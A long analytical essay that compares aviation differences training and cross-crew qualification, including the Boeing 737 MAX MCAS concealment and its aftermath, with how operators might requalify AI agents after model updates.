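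European rules also accept three takeoffs and landings spread over the two aircraft, but a pilot who flies the A320 along with the A330 or A340 must make at least one takeoff and landing in each aircraft every 45 days. The interval is 90 days for a pilot who flies the A330 and A340, which are more alike.

Regulators also let airlines alternate recurrent checks between related aircraft. In the FAA's sample plan, a pilot takes a proficiency check every six months, in the A330 one time and the A320 the next, so each aircraft comes up once a year. In each half of the year, the pilot also trains in the aircraft not being checked.

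Passing a differences check doesn't by itself reset the due date for these recurrent checks. The FAA's *AC 120-53A* (2008), an earlier edition of its circular, adopted the principle of checking pilots only at the level of the differences between related aircraft. Such a check might be a short oral exam on one system, whereas in a proficiency check the pilot has to show that they can fly the aircraft safely in general, including in emergencies.

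Under the European rules for CCQ, a pilot who takes the shortened skill test gets a rating that is valid for six months, instead of the usual year after a full test. A pilot who fails one item may retake it once, but one who fails two items fails the test and must take remedial training before another attempt. After two failed attempts in a row, the pilot has to take the full test. An operator could copy this arrangement fairly directly for an updated AI agent by approving it on less evidence, requiring more evidence sooner, and going back to the full test if it performs poorly.

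Credit also applies only to a particular pair of aircraft and a particular purpose. The FAA counts takeoffs in an A350 toward recency in the A320, but gives A350 pilots no credit for training or checking when they move to the A320, because nobody has completed that evaluation. The FAA doesn't infer this credit from related pairs, even though the A350 has a common type rating with the A330 and A330 pilots get credit toward the A320. Two acceptable steps can add up to a large difference. Similarly, if an operator skipped a version of an AI agent, tests of each update along the way would not establish how the newest version compares with the one the operator originally approved.

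### Airbus designed its aircraft to be similar

Airbus deliberately designed the similarity that earns this credit. According to IATA's white paper, when Airbus decided to launch the A320 in 1983, it already planned to add the A330 and A340 several years later, and it chose to make the aircraft as alike as possible for the pilot.

Much of the similarity comes from software. All three aircraft are fly-by-wire, meaning the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers that move the control surfaces. Airbus could therefore program aircraft of very different sizes to respond to the stick in much the same way. It also gave them similar cockpit layouts, displays and colour codes. When something fails, a screen shows the pilot what has gone wrong and lists the actions to take. Pilots read and carry out the list line by line on each aircraft, even if the actions differ.

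Software can fail, however, and these aircraft then fall back on simpler control laws with less protection. In direct law, the simplest, the stick commands the control surfaces more directly, and the aircraft can stall. For pilots moving from the A340 to the A320, the FAA's draft grades landing in one of these fallback modes E/E, the same as landing with a trim malfunction. A slat or flap malfunction en route is only B/A. This makes sense if the computers supply much of the similarity in handling, because a pilot then feels the difference between the aircraft most when the computers are doing less. The pattern isn't perfect, since rejected landings also require Level E training.

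Regulators have encouraged this kind of design. One stated aim of the FAA's *AC 120-53B* (2013), the edition before the current circular, was to get manufacturers to develop common characteristics between related aircraft. But *The Common/Same Type Rating*, a human factors paper, pointed out that keeping flight decks alike can delay new technology, including technology that would improve safety.

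For the comparison with AI, the design history matters at least as much as the grading system. Airbus deliberately kept certain behaviour constant for decades, and then had to demonstrate it to regulators with pilots at the controls. The developer of an updated AI model may not have made a similar commitment. If nobody designed the new version to act like the old one in the situations that matter, the operator has less reason, before testing, to expect credit to carry over.

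### Evidence on old habits

Similarity also carries the risk of negative transfer, psychologists' term for when something learned in one setting makes a person perform worse in another. The usual warning sign is that two tasks look alike but differ in some essential respect.

Aviation Week's *The Challenges Of Staying Qualified In Two Aircraft* describes a fleet of six business jets whose pilots routinely moved between them. On five of the jets, the indicator that shows whether the aircraft is above or below the correct descent path was on the left of the display instead of the standard right. Four of those five had a speed indicator on the right, so a pilot used to the standard layout could read speed as height out of habit. This mistake is much less likely when two cockpits look nothing alike.

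There is little research on how often negative transfer happens. Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025), in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions*, found only about a dozen recent studies, mostly from laboratory settings that had little to do with professional training. They interviewed ten training experts, eight of them from aviation. The experts could list cases from their own experience, but all agreed that their organisations don't commonly measure the effects of training, partly because regulators prescribe so much of it. A course can therefore meet the regulator's requirements for years while the habits it leaves trainees with go unnoticed.

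In the most relevant experiment, from 2005, Lyall and Wickens studied pilots moving between two airliner types from the same manufacturer. Their findings appear in PRISM's *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (2014). To study a worst case, they looked at a pilot who had flown only one type for six months, with no refresher on the other, and then had to fly the other. US airlines with approved mixed fleets typically let a pilot go up to three months without flying one of the aircraft. The researchers also chose the tasks on which their analysis predicted the most trouble, such as engine failures and missed approaches, in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away.

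Old habits made performance worse in only a small proportion of cases, though in more cases after the longer gap. Lyall and Wickens concluded that mixed fleet flying was quite feasible with these two types. That seems fair, since they had chosen conditions in which such negative transfer was likely to show up. They also used a looser statistical standard than usual, noting that the conventional one would have hidden many of the differences they found. A looser standard produces more false alarms, but it is probably the right choice for a safety study, because the usual standard would have let the researchers report almost no problem.

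One cause of the errors was that the airline used different procedures for an engine failure during takeoff on the two types, which also led to different missed approach procedures. The researchers expected that using the same procedures on both would remove most of the variation they saw in the manoeuvres. They also recommended common limits for crosswinds and for the height at which pilots disconnect the autopilot. The airline could make these changes by revising its own rules, without modifying the aircraft or lengthening the course.

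Lyall and New (2005), in *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*, applied a similar approach to the Boeing 767-400 and 777. They separated possible problems that might seriously affect a pilot's performance, which needed further tests, from minor ones that the airline could handle through procedures and training. They followed up the serious ones in a longitudinal study, using video of the pilots. This goes further than the standard difference tables because it starts from the errors a pilot might make and then looks for them over time.

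Sharing a type rating doesn't remove the problem. Soo, Mavin and Roth, in *Mixed-fleet flying in commercial aviation* (2016), observed pilots who flew one aircraft type with two different flight deck layouts. They argued that crew and equipment work together as a single system, and that the two layouts produced two different systems. Their study was anthropological and didn't measure how many errors the pilots made.

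An accident involving an ATR 72-600, a turboprop with a modern screen-based cockpit, suggests that errors of this kind can be serious. Travel Radar's *Mixed Fleet Flying (MFF)* reports that investigators listed the pilot's use of incorrect procedures during a missed approach as one probable cause. They recommended that the airline improve its training for pilots moving from the older ATR 72, which has a slightly different cockpit layout.

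Flying several similar aircraft may also weaken a pilot's sense of what is normal. In March 2009, an Emirates A340-500 with 275 people on board was preparing to leave Melbourne for Dubai. The first officer typed a takeoff weight of 262.9 tonnes into a laptop instead of 362.9, and the laptop calculated speeds and engine power for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. The crew missed the mistake in several further checks. The aircraft's tail struck the runway, and the aircraft ran off the end and hit a light and several antennae before climbing away.

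The Australian investigators, whose findings PRISM also reproduces, thought mixed fleet flying might have made such a mistake harder to notice. A takeoff speed that is wrong for one variant may be reasonable for another, so a pilot who sees many different figures may never develop a rule of thumb for any one variant. Airbus's difference tables would not necessarily reveal this weakness, because it comes from alternating between the aircraft rather than from any particular difference. The investigators said only that mixed fleet flying "appears to" make things worse. Crews in other accidents had also failed to spot implausible takeoff figures, so the problem isn't unique to mixed fleets. But the investigators did identify it as a significant safety issue that the available guidance on CCQ and mixed fleet flying didn't cover how to judge whether a takeoff speed was reasonable for the weight.

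Manufacturers and pilots have drawn opposite conclusions about the overall risk. Learmount and Phelan's *Is cross-crew qualification delivering its promises?*, written when Cathay Pacific was starting to fly the A330 and A340 with the same crews, reported Boeing's view that there was no evidence that moving between types had caused any serious accident. The later accidents make that view harder to defend, although neither shows that mixed fleets have more accidents per flight than other fleets. *Mixed Fleet Flying* (2015), a position paper from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, opposes both CCQ and mixed fleet flying on the grounds that switching between cockpits and procedures makes it very hard to stay highly competent. The federation accepts that some airlines will fly mixed fleets anyway, and wants specific restrictions on their training, operations and recency.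 Both groups have an interest in the question, since manufacturers want to sell families of aircraft and the outcome affects how airlines roster pilots.

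## The Boeing 737 MAX and undisclosed differences

The difference levels depend on the manufacturer's list of differences, and the FAA has no dedicated test for differences missing from it. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case. In 2017, the Flight Standardization Board set Level B, which requires no simulator practice, as the minimum training for pilots moving to the MAX from its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG). The board's report left out a piece of flight control software that played a central part in two crashes.

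### What MCAS did and how its range grew

The software is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines are larger and sit further forward than those on earlier 737s. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2020) explains that Boeing added MCAS because of this change, so that the MAX would handle consistently with the earlier aircraft. When the wing meets the air at a steep angle, called a high angle of attack, the engine housings produce extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity. This pushes the nose up, so the pilot needs less force to raise it further just as the aircraft approaches a stall. Certification rules don't allow the required force to drop in this way.

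MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted without a pilot command, but only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. As on Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, part of the similarity between the old and new versions came from software.

MCAS was originally designed for extreme manoeuvres at high speed, such as a steep, tightening turn at Mach 0.6 to 0.8. It activated only when it detected both a high angle of attack and unusually high acceleration, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved extending MCAS down to about Mach 0.2, which covers the speeds around takeoff and landing. Slow flight doesn't produce high acceleration,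 so the engineers removed that condition. The stabiliser also has less effect at low speed, so they let MCAS move it by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before.

The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down in ordinary flight. The pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but it would start again after five seconds if the sensor still showed a high angle. Boeing had designed the system for a rare manoeuvre, but it could now act repeatedly, and much more strongly, shortly after takeoff.

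### How the board came to leave it out

Boeing wanted Level B training from the beginning. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, identifies this as a design objective and describes a plan within Boeing to downplay MCAS. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to closer scrutiny and more training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, a system that 737 pilots already knew. This was narrowly accurate, since MCAS is part of the speed trim system. A difference can therefore be left off a list without anyone making a false statement about how the parts fit together.

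Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, handled much of the company's contact with the board. In March 2016, he asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training, arguing that pilots wouldn't notice it and that it operated only far outside normal flight. The board ran its T2 handling test and its T3 test of the differences course that July and August, and the FAA provisionally chose Level B.

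These tests were unlikely to expose the problem. T2, the main test for a shared type rating, compares handling, and MCAS makes the MAX handle like the NG when the sensor works. To find the danger, the board would have had to simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor and observe how the software responded. It had little reason to choose that failure for a system it believed was confined to extreme manoeuvres. According to a draft revision of its 737 report, the FAA repeated T2 in March 2019 with Boeing's revised flight control software and got the same result as in 2016.

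In November 2016, Forkner was flying a simulator when he noticed MCAS operating at low speed. He told a colleague in a chat message that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. He didn't correct what he had told the board, and in January 2017 he asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its draft report because it operated outside the normal range. The board's report, published on 5 July 2017, set differences training at Level B and didn't mention MCAS. Airlines based their courses on the report, and most MAX pilots didn't know MCAS existed.

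In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which was responsible for the board's report. Boeing's training grade was based on "incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS". But according to the agreement, other Boeing employees had disclosed the system's wider range to different FAA staff, who were responsible for deciding whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards.

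Some people in the FAA knew about the change, but the people setting the training grade did not. Even full disclosure to an organisation isn't enough if the information doesn't reach the office that needs it. An operator deciding how much to retest an updated AI agent could also lack information that someone else has, such as a change in the model's behaviour that the developer knows about but hasn't declared.

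### What a higher grade would have cost

Boeing had a financial incentive to avoid full flight simulator training for the MAX. According to the agreement, doing so saved the company $243.6 million by its own assessment. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required the airline's pilots to train in a simulator. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so the discount on that order alone would have been $150 million.

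The incentive also affected airlines that wanted more than the minimum training. The Seattle Times' *In key step for potential late-November ungrounding of Boeing's 737 MAX* reports that Boeing discouraged airlines, including Lion Air of Indonesia, from training their pilots in simulators. Airlines may exceed the board's minimum, but if some had started using simulators, Boeing would have found it harder to tell other customers, or the FAA, that a computer course was sufficient.

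Once a manufacturer has promised customers a low training grade, that promise also constrains the design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had rejected an MCAS indicator light. In 2019, Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, complained internally that managers had turned down a system for cross-checking airspeed readings, partly because of its cost and the training it might require. If every new cockpit feature puts the grade at risk, the manufacturer has a reason to leave out features that would help pilots understand a failure.

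The criminal fine did little to change this calculation. Under the US sentencing guidelines, prosecutors took Boeing's saving as the base fine and could multiply it by a number between one and two. They chose one, so the fine equaled the saving, $243.6 million. Suppose a company saves *G* by hiding a difference, has a probability *p* of being caught, and pays a fine of *mG* if caught. It profits on average whenever *pm* is less than one. With a multiplier of one, it profits on average unless it is certain to be caught. With a multiplier of two, it still does unless the chance of being caught is at least half.

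Boeing's total costs were much larger. The agreement also required $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the families of the people who died, and the grounding of the MAX cost the company billions more. But Boeing faced those costs because two aircraft crashed. A manufacturer that hides a difference and has no accident avoids them, so they deter concealment only if a manufacturer expects it to lead to an accident.

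### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew, who had no information about the system, countered it more than 20 times before losing control. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew landed safely after a third pilot riding in the cockpit suggested switching off the electric power to the stabiliser.

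In November, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to respond to such a fault with the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without a command. The FAA's emergency directive didn't name MCAS, but Boeing described the system in a message to airlines a few days later. Pilots now had training roughly equivalent to Level A.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and one of its sensors failed almost immediately. The crew switched off the electric power to the stabiliser, as the checklist required, and then had to move it with a hand wheel in the cockpit. According to The Seattle Times, they could barely turn the wheel because the aircraft was flying so fast that the air was holding the stabiliser in place. The crew restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on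 board and bringing the deaths in the two crashes to 346. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days.

### How the criminal cases ended

Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud in October 2021. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the expansion of MCAS and that he was a scapegoat for the company. The judge dismissed two of the charges, and in March 2022 a jury acquitted him of the other four after deliberating for less than two hours. Although prosecutors didn't prove that Forkner had committed a crime, the board still set its grade without knowing what MCAS could do.

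The case against Boeing lasted longer. The 2021 agreement would have ended the prosecution after three years if the company had met its terms. In May 2024, the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal that December. In 2025, the department and the company reached a new agreement, under which Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion and avoid prosecution. The judge dismissed the case that November, although many of the victims' families objected.

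Boeing's admission in 2021 is the closest thing to an official finding on the deception, but it is narrow. The Department of Justice attributed the deception to two pilots and considered the misconduct neither pervasive nor facilitated by senior management. The House committee's staff blamed a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The two accounts are partly compatible, because the prosecutors were looking for a crime and the committee for causes. But the committee's account explains more of what happened, because two technical pilots can't have been responsible for a training target that the company had built into the programme and its sales contracts.

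### Withheld information or an unsafe design

One explanation of the crashes is that the grading system failed because Boeing withheld information. If the board had known that MCAS could act repeatedly at low speed, it might have required simulator practice and would at least have kept the system in its report. The Lion Air crew would then have had a name for what was happening to them and perhaps some practice in stopping it. A crew could survive the fault, as one did on the aircraft's previous flight.

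Another explanation is that the design was unsafe regardless of training. The Ethiopian crash is strong evidence for this, because written information about the fault was available by then and the crew still lost control. Simulator training might still have saved them, since they had never practised the procedure at high speed. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took about 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. If a test pilot can respond too slowly, airlines can't safely rely on every ordinary crew to respond in time.

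In its later review, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second. Both are faults in the aircraft. None of the difference levels marks a change as unacceptable in itself. The engineers who certify the design make that decision, and some of them had heard about the expansion of MCAS.

The design seems to be the more fundamental cause, but this doesn't excuse the failure of the grading. The board's evaluation is one of the few occasions when pilots from outside the manufacturer use a new aircraft before airlines do. If the board had known about the system and tried a sensor failure in the simulator, it would have had a good chance of discovering how hard the failure was to handle. Boeing's silence left pilots with too little training and removed an independent chance to discover that the aircraft was unsafe.

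### What regulators changed

Regulators required changes to the aircraft before they let it fly again. AVweb's *737 MAX* lists the main ones. MCAS now has to use both angle-of-attack sensors, can no longer give multiple nose-down commands, and is limited in how far it can move the stabiliser in total. An alert that warns when the two sensors disagree became standard equipment.

The FAA also replaced the computer course. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) describes an evaluation with airline pilots of varied experience from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union. The regulators concluded that airline pilots needed ground training and practice in a full flight simulator before flying the MAX. Pilots practise moving the stabiliser by hand, recognising a runaway stabiliser, and dealing with one fault that sets off several alerts at once. They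 also learn to relieve the load on the stabiliser with the electric switches before cutting off the power, a step that directly addresses what happened on the Ethiopian flight.

In the FAA's latest draft, the grade for moving from the NG to the MAX is E*/B, where the asterisk refers to this special training. Pilots must also repeat the runaway stabiliser exercise at least once every 36 months. The grade rose from B to E even though the redesign had made MCAS much less dangerous. This suggests that Level B was too low for the original aircraft, that the crashes made regulators more cautious, or, probably, both. The MAX still shares a type rating with every earlier 737.

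Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires a company seeking approval for an airliner to tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls or change the aircraft's path without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. The company must also disclose any poor handling that would break the rules if software did not correct it. MCAS would have fallen under both requirements. Both apply whether the manufacturer regards the system as new or as part of an old one, so calling MCAS an addition to speed trim would no longer justify leaving it out.

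A duty to inform the FAA wouldn't by itself have solved the problem the Justice Department described, in which one part of the agency had information that another part lacked. It does make an omission easier to punish, because a company can no longer argue that nobody asked. The FAA also says it now relies less on manufacturers for evidence. When it approved the smaller 737 MAX 7 in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA, 2026).

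The Act also required the FAA to use airline pilots of varying experience in its evaluations, and the 2025 circular now calls for them. Expert test pilots are a poor check on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise an MCAS failure, because airline pilots can be much less experienced. The first officer of the Ethiopian flight had 361 flying hours.

### Changes that accumulate over a design's life

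The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Small changes between versions can add up, so the FAA's 2025 circular tells applicants to choose a base aircraft that reveals the changes accumulated over the design's life.

The grades in the FAA's 737 draft show how differences accumulate across generations. A pilot moving from the original 737 to the second generation, the 737 Classic, needs Level C training. Moving from the Classic to the NG also requires Level C, or Level D if the NG has a newer display format. Moving directly from the original to the NG requires Level D training and checking. The board hasn't evaluated moves from the original or the Classic to the MAX, although one type rating covers all of them.

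Comparing the MAX with the original 737 would show how far the design had drifted but not what today's pilots need to learn, because very few airline pilots still fly the original. For training, the most useful base aircraft is the one pilots are coming from. An applicant could make both comparisons, using the older aircraft to decide whether the shared rating still makes sense and the one pilots now fly to design the course.

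### The 737 MAX 10

The FAA certified the 737 MAX 10 (737-10), the largest member of the family, on 20 October 2026. AVweb describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act. Boeing still had a strong commercial interest in certification because the model accounts for 31 percent of its undelivered 737 orders, according to Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026).

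The aircraft has a new enhanced angle-of-attack system. The FAA (2025) called Boeing's proposal "synthetic", meaning that software computes an angle of attack from other measurements in addition to reading it from the physical sensors. This extra value makes it easier to identify a faulty sensor. Pilots also get switches to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, which can otherwise continue for the rest of a flight.

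The draft board report sets the training for this system at Level A, so pilots can learn how it works, what it displays and how the checklists differ by reading alone. The draft also grades all the other differences it lists between the 737-8 and the 737-10 as A/A, apart from some separate training on emergency exits.

The board had better evidence for this grade than it had in 2016. In May and June 2026, it compared the handling of the 737-10 with that of the 737-8 and evaluated the new angle-of-attack system in a Boeing simulator that doesn't move. The draft lists the eight pilots in the 737-10 evaluation, and the FAA says it has no such records for any earlier 737. Six came from the United States, Canada and Ireland, with between 2,600 and 21,578 hours of experience, and two were FAA pilots with 15,500 and 35,000 hours. But even the least experienced of the eight had about seven times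 as many hours as the Ethiopian first officer.

There is a case for Level A here, because every MAX pilot must already have completed the special simulator training, and recurrent training must include false high angle-of-attack readings. A pilot who forgot about the new switches would have to put up with a false warning, as pilots of older MAX aircraft do now. But a pilot who misunderstood the switches might silence a genuine stall warning, so it isn't clear that the system meets the FAA's safety condition for Level A. An A/B grade would guard against this misunderstanding without lengthening the training.

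The board did not evaluate the reverse move, from an aircraft with the system to one without it, and the draft refers pilots of the older aircraft to the existing special training. According to AVweb, airlines have until October 2029 to add the new protections to their existing MAX aircraft, so for up to three years a pilot may fly a 737-10 that has the system one day and a 737-8 that lacks it the next.

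## What corresponds to the pilot when an AI agent is updated

When an airline moves a pilot from the 737-8 to the 737-10, the aircraft changes and the pilot stays the same. The method depends on this. If a pilot fails a check during a board evaluation, the FAA doesn't count the failure against the pilot's licence, because the board is testing the aircraft. In the billing example, by contrast, the model update replaces the part of the agent that decides what to do and leaves its tools, instructions and permissions as they were.

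Anyone who wants to apply the aviation rules to AI agents has to decide what corresponds to the pilot. It could be the agent, with its tools as the aircraft, or the engineer who supervises the agent, with the agent as the aircraft. The updated model could also be like a pilot who has changed since qualifying. Five kinds of change show where each version of the analogy works: a new tool, new instructions, a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose), a new base model, and an unannounced change by the provider.

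### The agent as the pilot

This version works well when the model stays the same and the scaffold changes. Suppose the company gives its billing agent a tool for issuing refunds. The same model now operates a slightly different machine, much as a 737 pilot does after the airline installs a new radio. Engineers can list how the new set of tools differs from the old one and test the agent on those differences. They have an advantage over the FAA because an unchanged model keeps exactly the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, while a pilot's skills drift over time.

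New instructions fit the analogy less well. Their nearest counterpart is an airline's procedures, which the FAA's difference tables cover. But a procedure for an engine failure matters only when an engine fails, while an instruction to finish repairs as quickly as possible could affect everything the agent does, including tasks nobody had in mind. Stored memory is also a poor fit, because a pilot's memory is part of the pilot, while an agent's is stored in the scaffold. An engineer who clears it changes the "pilot" without changing the model.

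In this version of the analogy, a new base model is a new pilot. When a captain with 10,000 hours retires, the airline can't credit those hours to the replacement, even if both trained at the same flying school. Taken strictly, the analogy therefore rules out delta requalification for a new base model and requires the whole qualification again. It gives no clear answer for a fine-tuned model, because aviation rules have no category for a pilot who is mostly the same person. If the provider swaps the model without telling anyone, the equivalent is a different person flying on the captain's licence.

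### The supervisor as the pilot

If the engineer is the pilot and the agent is the aircraft, an update changes the aircraft rather than the pilot, which is the situation the aviation rules were written for. The engineer has spent four months learning where the agent tends to go wrong. After an update, some of that knowledge is out of date, so the engineer needs differences training.

There is experimental evidence that updating an AI system to be more accurate can make its users' decisions worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95 percent accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. She has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she may make worse decisions about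 them than before.

The researchers tested the idea with a game. Online workers labelled objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 percent of the time. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for declining the advice and getting the right answer another way. Accepting all the advice earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

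Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 percent. For some workers, the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, such as mistakes on small blue squares, and these teams did better than teams with no update. For others, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it used to get right, and these teams did worse than teams that kept the less accurate version.

The payments explain why. A worker who knows exactly where the 80 percent version fails earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object on average, and perfect knowledge of the 85 percent version would raise this to 3.4 cents. But suppose all of the new errors fall on objects the worker has learned to trust, and the worker doesn't adjust. The average then falls to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents. The improved accuracy adds at most 0.2 cents per object, while relying on outdated knowledge can cost 3 cents. That is the worst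 case, and the researchers set a high penalty to imitate high-stakes work. Still, average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a supervisor can carry on as before.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

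A compatibility score of 1 means that the update caused no regressions. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved performance in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. In the worst comparison, the better classifier misclassified 60 percent of the cases that the old one had classified correctly. The models were small and the change in training data was large, so the figures are weak evidence about modern AI agents, but the distinction between improving and staying compatible still applies.

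Developers can train for compatibility. The researchers changed the usual training loss from *L* to *L* + *λD*, where *D* penalises errors only on examples that the old version got right and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. At first, increasing *λ* made the update more compatible while barely reducing its accuracy, though high compatibility could require a larger loss of accuracy. This training method is the closest AI counterpart to Airbus's decision to make the A320 and A330 respond alike. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by fitting updates to individual users. One version improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 72 percent for one group of users but worsened it by about 21 percent for another.

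Useful differences training for a supervisor would have to show how the update changed where the agent makes errors. A bulletin announcing a higher average score, which is roughly Level A training, wouldn't have helped the workers in the game. Engineers might instead practise on tasks that the old and new versions handle differently. They would probably relearn more slowly than the workers, who saw the result of every decision immediately, whereas a bad billing repair might go unnoticed for weeks.

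Several authors have argued that people who oversee autonomous systems need qualifications of their own. According to *Assured Autonomy* (2020), human operators would still need some kind of licence even if engineers could provide strong assurance about the system itself. *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (2022) cites a proposal by Wing to replace the current driver's licence with a specialised one for operating an autonomous vehicle. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, suggests that regulators might sometimes certify only particular combinations of people and systems because they work together dependably. If the billing agent and its supervisor were certified as a pair, updating the agent or changing the supervisor would reopen the approval.

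But this version covers only work that somebody supervises. Before the update, the company had stopped reviewing the agent's small changes, and it wants to restore that permission. Training the engineers can't make the new model safe on changes they don't read. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a US thesis, describes the same difficulty for naval officials. When they clear an aircraft as safe to fly, they assume that a qualified pilot will fly it and take responsibility for it, but an autonomous aircraft has no such pilot.

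### The updated model as an altered pilot

A fine-tuned model is like a pilot returning to work after a serious head injury, who might fly as well as ever or might have lost one particular ability. The examiner would have to test what the pilot can still do, because a list of differences between aircraft wouldn't show it. Similarly, the fine-tuned model has a lot in common with the version that was approved for autonomy, but nobody knows in advance exactly how much. If the model is treated as a product instead, the equivalent is a modified aircraft that engineers have to approve again, though they can usually see which parts the manufacturer changed.

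Proposals to license machines are useful here because they require the machine itself to qualify. *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (Degroat, 2015) reports that Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan wanted self-driving vehicles to pass a licensing test, as people do. One of their reasons was that driving performance will vary between manufacturers because their sensors, maps and software vary. According to an article in Fortune (2015), a driverless car, unlike a teenage learner, wouldn't get better at driving in bad weather by practicing in good weather. It could improve only through a software upgrade, although the article acknowledged that machine learning might change this.

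That difference also applies to earned autonomy. A human pilot's 900 flights are evidence of skill and also help build it. If an agent's weights stay fixed and it keeps no memory between tasks, 900 successful repairs show how good it already was but don't make it any better. Replacing the model therefore removes most of what the record was evidence about.

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) sets out a more detailed scheme for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. An authority would license a system for particular missions in particular conditions, as a driving licence allows someone to drive a car but not a bus. The developer would have to make a claim about each property that matters, supply evidence and explain why the evidence supports the claim. A reconnaissance drone might first get a licence for light winds over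 flat ground, then for either stronger winds or obstacles but not both, and finally for general use.

After the system was upgraded or learned something new, testers would repeat tests to see whether it was still dependable and then license the new configuration. The permitted range of missions could grow or shrink. If it shrank, the operator might be able to restore the original version, which no airline can do with a pilot. Tate and colleagues also warn that a design change can invalidate the arguments behind earlier certifications, and therefore any licence that relies on those certifications. After making the change work, engineers would then have to do more work to relicense the system.

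This is close to delta requalification. An operator keeps the old evidence where the argument for it still holds after the update and collects new evidence where it doesn't. But Tate and colleagues didn't have a method for deciding how much of the old evidence remains valid. They thought research was still needed to develop a theory of how to combine pieces of evidence and to design affordable repeat tests.

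*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) also proposes changing permissions in stages. Regulators would keep revising the permitted uses and the contexts for each, instead of setting a single test in advance. The paper cites the US Food and Drug Administration's procedures as proof that this kind of certification can work, but notes that regulators couldn't apply them directly to software.

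Others put more weight on the exam. Henry Liu argues in *Fortune* (2024) that companies confident enough to deploy self-driving cars widely should find a basic competency test easy, but he acknowledges that no test could prevent every crash. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust than technical checklists. That is plausible, but it calls for caution because people may trust a familiar exam for reasons that apply only to human candidates.

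Licensing exams leave out a lot that examiners take for granted in people. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends identifying these untested assumptions before using a human licence as a model for certifying software. For example, a pilot may notice an odd sound or vibration that no simulator reproduces. Examiners also assume that a pilot wants to stay alive and so won't crash on purpose. In flight tests analysed in the naval thesis, an autonomous system doing a job reserved for qualified pilots succeeded in controlled conditions but failed in unanticipated conditions where a pilot would have used judgement.

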